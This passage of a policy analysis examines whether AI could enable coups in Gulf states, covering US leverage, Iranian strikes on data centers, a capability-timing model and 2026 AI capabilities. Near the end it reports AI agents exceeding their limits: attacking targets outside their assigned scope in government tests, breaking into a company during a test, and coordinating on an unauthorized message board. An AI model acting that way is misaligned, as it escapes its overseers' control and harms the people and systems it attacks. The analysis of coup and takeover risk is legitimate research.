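Threatening to withhold weapons may be more effective while Iran remains dangerous. Gulf air forces need American parts and technicians, and all the Gulf states need more interceptors to shoot down Iranian missiles. AGSI reports that the war has used up between half and two-thirds of the US stock of certain interceptors, which could take at least five years to replace. Washington will therefore have to choose who gets new ones, and a usurper would be in a poor position to demand them. But because of the same shortage, Gulf governments could also learn to manage without American help.

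The United States could also use force. Al Dhafra is on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, and Stargate UAE is near the base, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. But a commander there would need orders from the president, who would first have to decide, perhaps overnight, which member of the Al Nahyan family was the lawful ruler. Even a successful operation might change little. After American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, his vice president took over, and Washington dealt with her government.

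These measures would work best against a faction with no plausible claim to rule, especially one that seemed friendly to Iran or China. A colonel leading a coup would probably fit this description. The possibility that Washington might refuse to recognize him could also deter him from trying and other officers from joining him.

### Why Washington might accept the winner

The United States has usually accepted changes of ruler in the Gulf when the new ruler came from the ruling family and wanted to stay friendly with Washington. It quickly recognized Hamad bin Khalifa after he deposed his father in Qatar in 1995. Hamad's government then built Al Udeid, which became the largest American base in the Middle East. In February 2017, the CIA gave a medal to Mohammed bin Nayef, the Saudi crown prince, for his work against terrorism. When he lost his position in June, President Trump called the new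 crown prince to congratulate him.

American law wouldn't force a president to act either. It restricts aid to a country after a coup, but only if the coup removed an elected head of government. A coup against a Gulf monarch wouldn't qualify, and the monarchies pay for their own weapons anyway. After Egypt's army removed an elected president in 2013, the Obama administration avoided deciding whether a coup had occurred so it wouldn't have to apply the law.

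Data centers would give Washington another reason to accept a new ruler. CSIS argues that AI computing could tie the United States to the Gulf as oil did, with Washington relying on the region to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relying on American technology. CSIS doesn't discuss coups, but its argument applies to them. A prince who seized power in Abu Dhabi could promise on the first day to honor every contract with OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft. Punishing him would put American companies' investments at risk, and Washington could avoid that risk by accepting him.

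Those companies have become more involved since the strikes. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's crown prince attended the signing of the oil company's agreement with OpenAI in November and met OpenAI's chief executive. If an American president opposed a new ruler, several of the country's largest companies might object.

For now, though, data centers are probably a minor reason compared with oil, bases and Gulf investment in the United States. The Gulf has at most a few percent of the world's AI computing power, and American companies could move most of their work elsewhere. Moving it would be much harder if the full five gigawatts opened and customers across Asia and Africa depended on them.

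The data centers also give Washington a reason to prevent a coup. Fighting in Abu Dhabi could damage them, and a plotter might let Chinese companies use them. American intelligence officers who discovered a plot would have good reason to warn the ruler. If the plot succeeded, the same investments would give Washington a reason to make a deal with the winner. A plotter who used AI to take over quickly and with little bloodshed would leave Washington less time to help the old ruler and would make the new one easier to accept.

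The American check is probably strongest against outsiders, whom Gulf families and armies already resist. It is weaker against a brother or son of the ruler, who can present his takeover as a family decision. It may not exist against a self-coup, because the ruler Washington already recognizes would still be in office and nobody else would have a claim to American support.

### Iranian strikes on data centers

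The war began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader. Iran retaliated against the Gulf states that host American forces. A ceasefire in April and a 14-point deal in June did not end the war permanently. By late November the fighting had paused again, but 72news.ru reported that it could resume.

In March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. In September, Amazon said it still hadn't been able to restore several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*. Khazna's data centers kept running throughout, one of its executives told Khaleej Times.

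Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States helped make the data centers targets by also using them for its military. In March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named G42 and 17 American companies as potential targets. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map purportedly showing the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

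Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, repeated the threat in October. He said Iran had not yet put data centers on its list of targets but would destroy many of them if the war resumed, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran threatens to strike US technology infrastructure*. His claim that they were not yet targets is hard to reconcile with the drones that had already hit Amazon. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reported on November 30 that Rezaei had told CNN an attack on data centers could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century". He has an obvious interest in exaggerating, since the threat is meant to deter another American attack.

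Iran has shown that it can hit well-defended places. A Reuters investigation, published by MarineLink as *Inside Iran's Precision Strikes on Port, Energy Infrastructure* (2026), counted at least 135 attacks by Iran and its allies on 84 infrastructure sites in the Gulf. They struck the Emirati port of Fujairah at least 19 times, although American-made Patriot missiles were about three kilometers away. TVN24's *Skala zniszczeń w Zatoce Perskiej była ukrywana. Nowe ustalenia*, a Polish summary of the investigation, adds that an attack on the Barakah nuclear plant in May forced one of its four reactors onto emergency power.

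Reuters reported in June that the UAE had released at least $3 billion of frozen Iranian money, and that Iran had agreed in return to stop attacking Emirati infrastructure. The UAE denied both the deal and the release. A senior Iranian official confirmed that the money had moved but said this was unrelated to the attacks. Reuters found no further strikes on Emirati infrastructure. If Reuters's account is right, the UAE was unwilling to rely on American protection alone, and a new ruler might also be able to make a deal with Iran if Washington refused to help him.

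### The new plan for the campus

In September, Reuters reported, based on six anonymous sources, that the UAE was quietly changing its plan for the five-gigawatt campus. Four of the sources said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single site. Officials were also considering air defenses and putting some buildings underground. Two sources said the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go into facilities inside mountains. The first gigawatt would stay at the original site, with some added protection.

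G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details to meet security standards. This is consistent with the report, because a company can build the first phase on schedule while officials redesign the rest. Reuters couldn't determine how close officials were to a final plan, and the government doesn't seem to have announced one by the end of November. In October, The National repeated the Reuters account and warned that each extra site would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. Splitting a cluster can also slow the training of large models, though it has less effect on running them.

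So far there is little sign that the war has delayed the first phase. Khazna's executive said the company had bought hundreds of pieces of equipment early and stored them on site, so deliveries caused no problems. In El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an executive at a state-owned AI company said that work "never stopped". Both companies want to reassure customers, but nobody seems to have published evidence of a long delay.

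Later phases are more exposed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a short war that delayed a typical project by six months, raised construction costs other than computing equipment by 10 percent, and added an annual insurance charge of 0.5 percent of the investment. A data center in the UAE would then be worth about 1.7 percent less over its lifetime than one in the United States. After a longer war, with a year's delay and double the extra costs, it would be worth 7.8 percent less, and the UAE would fall from first to sixth of the ten countries they compared. They call these estimates highly uncertain. If the estimates are roughly right, investors might still build in the UAE after a long war if the government covered part of the cost.

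### How the war could change the risk of a coup

The strikes make a large data center less useful to a plotter. Iran's attack on Amazon showed that a few drones can put one out of action for months. An attacker doesn't need to hit the servers if he can cut off their power, cooling or network. We can only infer that a usurper would face such an attack, but a hostile neighbor or pilots loyal to the ousted ruler could probably carry one out.

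If the campus were spread over many sites, a plotter would have to seize more buildings and win over more staff to control all of the computing power. But he might need only one site, and the others would be harder for his opponents to find and destroy. With backup power, a seized site would also keep running for longer after the people who controlled the national grid cut it off.

Who guards a data center may matter more than its physical defenses. Marks argues in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that the Gulf states should treat large data centers as national security assets and include them in their military air defenses. This makes sense against Iranian missiles, but it could also station soldiers at the sites permanently and give officers a say in who may enter. If the government later wanted to take a data center from its American operator, its troops would already be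 there. Reuters' sources mention interceptors and jamming equipment but don't say who would operate them, so military control of the sites is still an inference.

The mountain facilities would matter most if they ran AI as well as storing data. The armed forces would probably want few foreigners inside, which would leave fewer people who could refuse an order or report it abroad. But the country's main mountains are in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, not near the capital. The rulers of those emirates sit on the Federal Supreme Council and might ask for some say over what happens there. Alternatively, the federal army might gain a permanent, secret base where it had less of a presence before.

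Marks also recommends two measures that would reduce the risk. Essential services would keep backup systems that work without AI, and contracts would let operators move critical work to allied countries within minutes. With the backups, some officials who could still refuse an order would keep their jobs. An operator able to move its models abroad during a missile attack could do the same during a coup, if its staff didn't need the government's permission. There is no evidence yet that the UAE has adopted either measure for this project.

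The war has led the UAE, Saudi Arabia and three of their neighbors to ban certain photographs and videos of strike damage and restrict reporting on it, according to MarineLink. They have good military reasons for this, but the restrictions could also help a government hide who was running a damaged data center, or conceal troops moving in during the early stages of a coup.

American export policy is the clearest documented link between the war and the means for a coup, because BIS cited Emirati support in the war when it exempted the UAE's armed forces from chip licences. It isn't publicly known whether the armed forces now use AI in ways they would have avoided in peacetime. A longer war could delay the large data centers that American companies are to run and give the armed forces a reason to build smaller ones of their own.

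## Where the risk would come first

Even if AI made a coup feasible in the Gulf, it might do so somewhere else first. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the countries that develop the strongest models. Other writers expect the first cases in poorer countries that only use those models. The weak checks on Gulf rulers are a reason to expect the first cases in the Gulf instead. There may also be no clear first country, because a developer can release a model to most of the world on the same day.

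### The countries that develop the models

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside can, and perhaps never to release some of them. Using AI for AI research can help a company build its next model faster, and competitors learn less about models that stay private. Davidson and colleagues give two early examples. Anthropic developed one version of its Claude model between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated a model called o3 in December 2024 and still hadn't released it four months later. Some of the companies' employees can also use versions without most of the safeguards that make public models refuse dangerous requests.

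A company may also release a model but withhold some of its capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, and nothing suggests that anyone planned to use Astra to take power, but the restriction left a few people with a hacking tool that nobody else could use.

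Anthropic had done something similar with Claude Mythos a few months earlier. Its Project Glasswing program let companies such as Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this a useful precedent but raises the concern that one company decided who could protect themselves. It suggests that plotters might try to pressure or infiltrate whichever company controls the best model. A commenter compared such a model to the radio station in Libya's 1969 coup and argued that the temptation to seize it would grow the longer it stayed private.

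This is a good reason to expect the first opportunity in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. But early access helps only someone who can use it to take control of a state. A few people with the world's best hacking model would still have to deal with the courts, fifty state governments and an army. Davidson told AXRP that coups are very rare in robust democracies, and that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect one another to be. He was more worried about executive coups, and mentioned Hungary as a recent example of a leader gradually removing checks on his power.

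Rival developers are another obstacle to a coup, because they can test one another's models and sell the government an alternative. Davidson and colleagues think the risk would be much higher if one project pulled far ahead. They expect the number of leading projects to fall as models become more expensive, and think a government might merge the remaining ones for security. If that happened in the United States, which leads in AI, the risk of a coup there would be higher than it is now.

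### The Gulf

The risk could come first in the Gulf because less capable AI might be enough there. A US president who wanted to escape the limits on his power might need AI that could outmaneuver judges, legislators and the press, and eventually replace soldiers. A Gulf ruler has much less to overcome. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that authoritarian governments have usually faced two limits that AI could weaken. A growing economy needs skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and a strong army can become a rival to the ruler. If weaker AI is enough to remove such limits in the Gulf, a model that poses little danger to the American government could threaten the Emirati government.

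But some rulers may not need AI to seize power. The Saudi king removed his most powerful relatives from their posts in 2017 without it, so AI would entrench such a ruler rather than make a seizure newly feasible. A Gulf colonel, by contrast, might need better AI than an officer in a much poorer republic would, because the monarchies have spent decades protecting themselves against coups.

The argument is therefore strongest for people between these two extremes, such as a UAE president who wanted to overpower the other emirates or an official who oversaw both security and AI. Both would face real obstacles but start from a strong position.

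### A simple model of timing

A simple model can show how early access and weak checks trade off. It is only an illustration. Suppose that one number measures how capable an AI system is, and that a country is "exposed" when the AI available to someone there passes the level its institutions can withstand. The Gulf gets each new model later than the people who develop it in the United States. But its weaker checks mean that it becomes exposed at a lower level. Its head start is the time AI takes to improve from the lower level to the higher one:

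head start = difference between the two levels ÷ pace of progress

The Gulf is exposed first only if its delay in getting new models is shorter than this head start.

One possible scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score for each model. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. A separate Epoch AI estimate, which starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024, is 14 points a year.

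Suppose Gulf institutions are weaker than American ones, so that a coup there requires AI that scores 10 points lower. The 10-point figure is invented, and equals half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At 15 points a year, AI takes eight months to improve by that much. If the Gulf gets new models four months after American insiders, roughly the delay for the version of Claude that Anthropic released in June 2024, a coup becomes feasible there four months before it does in the United States. If progress doubles to 30 points a year, the 10 points take only four months, which equals the delay, so coups become feasible in both places at the same time.

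The table shows how the result changes with the pace of progress and the length of the delay.

| Pace of progress (points a year) | Head start from weaker checks | With a 4-month delay | With a 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 months | Gulf 11 months earlier | Gulf 8 months earlier |
| 15 | 8 months | Gulf 4 months earlier | Gulf 1 month earlier |
| 30 | 4 months | Same time | Gulf 3 months later |
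| 135 | About 1 month | Gulf about 3 months later | Gulf about 6 months later |

The last row has some support in a forecast that Davidson and colleagues cite. In it, Davidson gives a 40 percent chance that, in the four months after AI takes over all AI research, better software alone will produce as much progress as the previous three years did. At 15 points a year, that would be 45 points in four months. Weak checks would then give the Gulf a head start of less than four weeks, and almost any delay in access would cancel it. Under the model, coups are more likely to become feasible first in the Gulf if AI keeps improving at its recent pace, but in the countries that do the research if AI research suddenly speeds up.

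China could be exposed early in either case. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If China's institutions were as easy to overcome as the Gulf's in this example, it would be exposed a month before the United States and three months after the Gulf. But its leaders could demand early access to Chinese companies' unreleased models, and no foreign supplier could cut them off. During a sudden acceleration in Chinese AI research, China's leaders would have much of the advantage that American insiders have.

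### What hosting changes in the model

Hosting a data center can change the delay and how much AI someone can run, but it doesn't directly change how much a country's institutions can withstand.

Hosting would matter most if a UAE ministry wouldn't put its records on foreign servers and, without a local data center, would wait a year for machines it trusts. With that 12-month delay, the UAE would be exposed four months after the United States. If a data center in Abu Dhabi cut the delay to four months, the UAE would be exposed four months before the United States. The UAE wants to keep 90 percent of its government AI agents on secure infrastructure, which suggests that some ministries might wait.

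But if the same ministry were willing to rent models that run in Virginia, it could already have them after four months, and a local data center would not speed up its access. For most uses, access was already quick before Stargate UAE opened. By then, Abu Dhabi's state oil company had given ChatGPT to tens of thousands of employees.

Computing power could matter a little more than this suggests, because a model can give better answers when it has more time to reason. Davidson and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 20 percent to about 80 percent with more computing power. If extra chips raised a model's score on Epoch AI's index by 2.5 points, they would make up for two months of delay at the current pace of progress, but someone could rent those chips abroad.

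Hosting also matters after a supplier cuts off access, because a government with its own chips could switch to open-weight models. If those models were seven months behind, the Gulf states in the example would still be exposed slightly before the United States.

### States without large data centers

Many other countries have weak checks on their rulers and can use the same models. *AI-enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the danger will appear first in countries that use frontier AI without producing it. A developer may take care that its model won't help with a coup in Washington but pay less attention to how the model behaves elsewhere. The post cites Anthropic's dispute with the US defense department over mass surveillance, arguing that the company insisted on protection for Americans but not for other people.

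The post also suggests that a foreign company or government might help a small local group take power in return for minerals or market access. Its example is the United Fruit Company, whose large landholdings helped bring about a coup in Guatemala in 1954. More recently, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia track opposition politicians, which Huawei denied. Davidson told AXRP that the few coups private companies have arranged mostly involved rich American companies in very poor countries.

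Research on ordinary coups gives this answer some support. *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?*, from the London School of Economics, finds that failing institutions are a better warning sign than growth, inflation or poverty, which are weak predictors by themselves. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* similarly predicts that advanced AI will do disproportionate harm where state institutions are weak and armed conflict recurs. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have few legal checks on their rulers, but neither state is failing.

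A commenter on the LessWrong post about Mythos proposed three signs that a country would be at risk from AI-assisted attacks: its government is weak, depends on a few digital systems, and has little control over its army. The UAE fits only the second, and its dependence is growing as ministries connect to a single AI gateway. A fragile republic with an unpaid army might fit all three.

A ministry in almost any country can open an account with an AI company on the same day as one in Abu Dhabi. If the company refuses, the ministry can run open-weight models on a few servers of its own or on chips rented abroad. It is hard to say how long it would have to wait for a good enough open-weight model. Chinese companies publish many of the best ones, so the seven-month gap that Epoch AI found is a rough guide, though some Chinese models are closed. Davidson and colleagues write that groups with less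 money can often match the frontier one to two years later.

This difference could change the order in which countries become exposed. If a country is as easy to overcome as the Gulf in the earlier example, and its plotters can use only open-weight models, it would be exposed a month before the United States with a delay of seven months, or four months after with a delay of a year. Data centers would give the Gulf an advantage over such a country only if they got it better models sooner.

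The main objection is that AI may be of little use for a coup in these countries. A government that keeps its records on paper can't hand them to a loyal AI system, and an army without drones or networks offers little for a hacker to take over. Officers in poor countries also carry out coups without AI. If future plotters used a chatbot to draft their first broadcast but soldiers still did all the work that mattered, the coup wouldn't be AI-enabled. The Gulf states have gone much further in putting AI into government, which gives a plotter more to use but also gives the ruler better surveillance.

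### One release, many countries

AI-enabled coups may become feasible in many countries at about the same time. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* predicts that other companies will quickly match Mythos's hacking abilities and that open-weight models will follow. Once anyone can download such a model, plotters in dozens of countries could start using it within days. The location of the first coup might then depend on local events, such as a ruler falling ill or an army going unpaid.

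AI progress also comes in jumps, but the timing model treats it as smooth. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 137 in September 2024 to about 143 in December, when OpenAI released o1. At the average pace, that six-point gain would have taken about five months. If the most capable AI that several countries' institutions could withstand scored between 137 and 143, those countries would all have become exposed at once when o1 came out. A gap of 10 points between the Gulf and the United States would be larger than that jump, so the two would still become exposed in the same order. Countries with smaller gaps between them, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, would probably become exposed at the same time.

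But a general release also helps people trying to stop a coup. Companies can use a hacking model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems, which makes those weaknesses less valuable to attackers. Davidson and colleagues argue that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. A model released to everyone may therefore be less dangerous than one that only a few people can use.

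The size of the reduction depends on who can defend themselves. Apple can fix a weakness in its phones within days, but a ministry with old software and no security staff may leave the same weakness open for years. Even with a simultaneous release, countries with poor defenses would remain exposed for longer. The Gulf states might do better than most because they can pay for good security.

### What a single scale leaves out

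The timing model depends on a single number for capability, and no such number measures how useful AI would be in a coup. Globaia points out that the scale of Epoch AI's index is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and that earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI recalculates them. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the leading model in September 2024 was five points wide, half the gap the example assumes between Gulf and American institutions.

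Epoch AI found that models' scores on different tests are closely correlated, even across subjects, which is some evidence that one number can describe general ability fairly well. Yet Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses four measures, including one for mathematics and one for how long a task AI can complete. None of the four tests whether AI can identify military officers who are about to change sides.

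In the AXRP interview, Davidson expected AI to gain different skills at different times. Developers can easily check whether a computer program works, so training improves coding quickly. Models also learn persuasion from the many conversations in their training data. Political strategy is harder to teach, because a plan may take months to succeed or fail and it is hard to tell which step determined the result. A country whose rulers are most vulnerable to hacking could therefore be exposed years before one where a plotter would need a brilliant political strategist.

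A country's resistance can't be reduced to one number either. The Saudi system is fairly strong against a colonel but very weak against a king. Resistance can also change over time, since better security can raise the level of AI that a country can withstand and a president who dismisses independent judges can lower it. The example's invented gap of 10 points gives the Gulf an eight-month head start. With a gap of 2 points, the head start would be seven weeks, and the United States would be exposed first.

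The model also doesn't estimate whether anyone will act. The Gulf has only two large AI hosts, while many other countries have weak governments and ambitious officers. Suppose each exposed state has a 3 percent chance of a coup attempt per year. If the two Gulf states are exposed four months before the United States, the chance of an attempt in at least one of them during those months is about 2 percent. If thirty fragile states are exposed only one month before the United States, the chance of at least one attempt during that month is about 7 percent. These numbers are invented too, but they show that the first country to be exposed might not be the first to have a coup.

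### What AI could do by late 2026

The model can be used to compare countries, but not to predict when any of them will be exposed. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5. Nobody knows whether an AI-enabled coup would require a score of 170 or 250. A more useful comparison is with the AI that Davidson and colleagues assume, which outperforms top human experts and can control robots that replace soldiers.

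By the autumn of 2026, AI had come closest to this in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29 percent of runs, the model attacked simulated software suppliers outside its assigned targets, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6 percent. Such attacks could help someone break into a ministry's or an army's network.

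AI persuasion may be almost as advanced. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. But a general deciding whether to join a coup has much more to lose than someone asked for a small donation, and he would want to know what other generals were doing.

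AI was less reliable at long projects. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, and said its tests couldn't measure longer tasks reliably. Planning a coup takes weeks or months, and a plotter couldn't rely on a system that fails half the time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes two tests in which AI did all the engineering for a research project, but the researchers whose questions it was trying to answer rejected both results.

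Weapons development seems further behind, from what is public. Anthropic said in June 2026 that a version of its best model without safeguards could significantly help well-equipped attackers, but judged it hadn't reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Robots that can replace soldiers are even further off. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that robotics needs much more progress before robots can match people at all physical tasks.

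The most important gap may be that AI systems don't reliably obey. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and organized it on an unauthorized message board. Two months later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that a newer version of Astra hadn't reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. A plotter would have good reason to fear that such a system would expose him or pursue a different goal. Davidson and colleagues think people are less likely to stage a coup with AI that is obviously disobedient, though they might do so with AI that only seemed loyal.

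The post *The coup that arrived early* claims that Mythos and Project Glasswing have made the scenarios of Davidson and colleagues look like descriptions of the present. The claim is fair for exclusive access, because a few companies did hold hacking tools that others couldn't use. It is much less convincing for the rest of the scenarios, which need loyal AI inside armies and governments.

In some places, a coup could succeed with a smaller role for AI. A reply to the post about Mythos on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that a coup would take less capable AI than the superintelligence many people worry about. Both of Qatar's successful palace coups needed only a few soldiers and the army's acceptance. A future plotter might need AI only to read a rival's messages or disable his phone for a few hours. If so, the first AI-enabled coup could come well before robot soldiers. It would probably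 happen in a country where a small group already has most of what it needs to seize power.

### What is at stake in each place

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways the leaders of a coup in a frontier state might come to dominate other countries. The leaders could stop others from developing powerful AI, invent weapons as important as nuclear ones, or keep their economy growing faster than everyone else's. Davidson wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to begin with a coup in the country that led in AI. Ruling the world this way would require a very large technological lead, which no country seems to have today.

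A usurper in Abu Dhabi would start with much less. He would control oil, state funds and perhaps some very large data centers, but he would depend on other countries for the next generation of chips and models. Davidson and colleagues think outsiders could stop the leaders of a coup in one state from keeping power forever, unless treaties barred outside interference. Even so, people in the UAE might live under such a regime for a long time.

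People elsewhere could also copy a coup in a host state. *AI-enabled coups will happen first in developing countries* warns that people could test methods of control in countries with weak safeguards and later use them in the countries that built the AI. But the first such coup would alert developers and other countries to the danger. Developers might then change their models and contracts, and armies might check whose orders their AI systems follow. Whether the warning helped would depend partly on how much time other countries had, which in the timing example is four months for the United States.

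For preventing the worst outcome, where a coup first becomes feasible matters less than how many people it could affect. If a coup in a frontier state could affect ten times as many people as one in the Gulf, it would deserve more attention even if it were several times less likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping access to frontier AI open to many parties, within and between countries. Broad access within the United States would make it harder for one company or official to take control. But sharing access between countries could also give a Gulf ruler better models sooner, so the policy might reduce the largest risk while bringing a smaller one forward.
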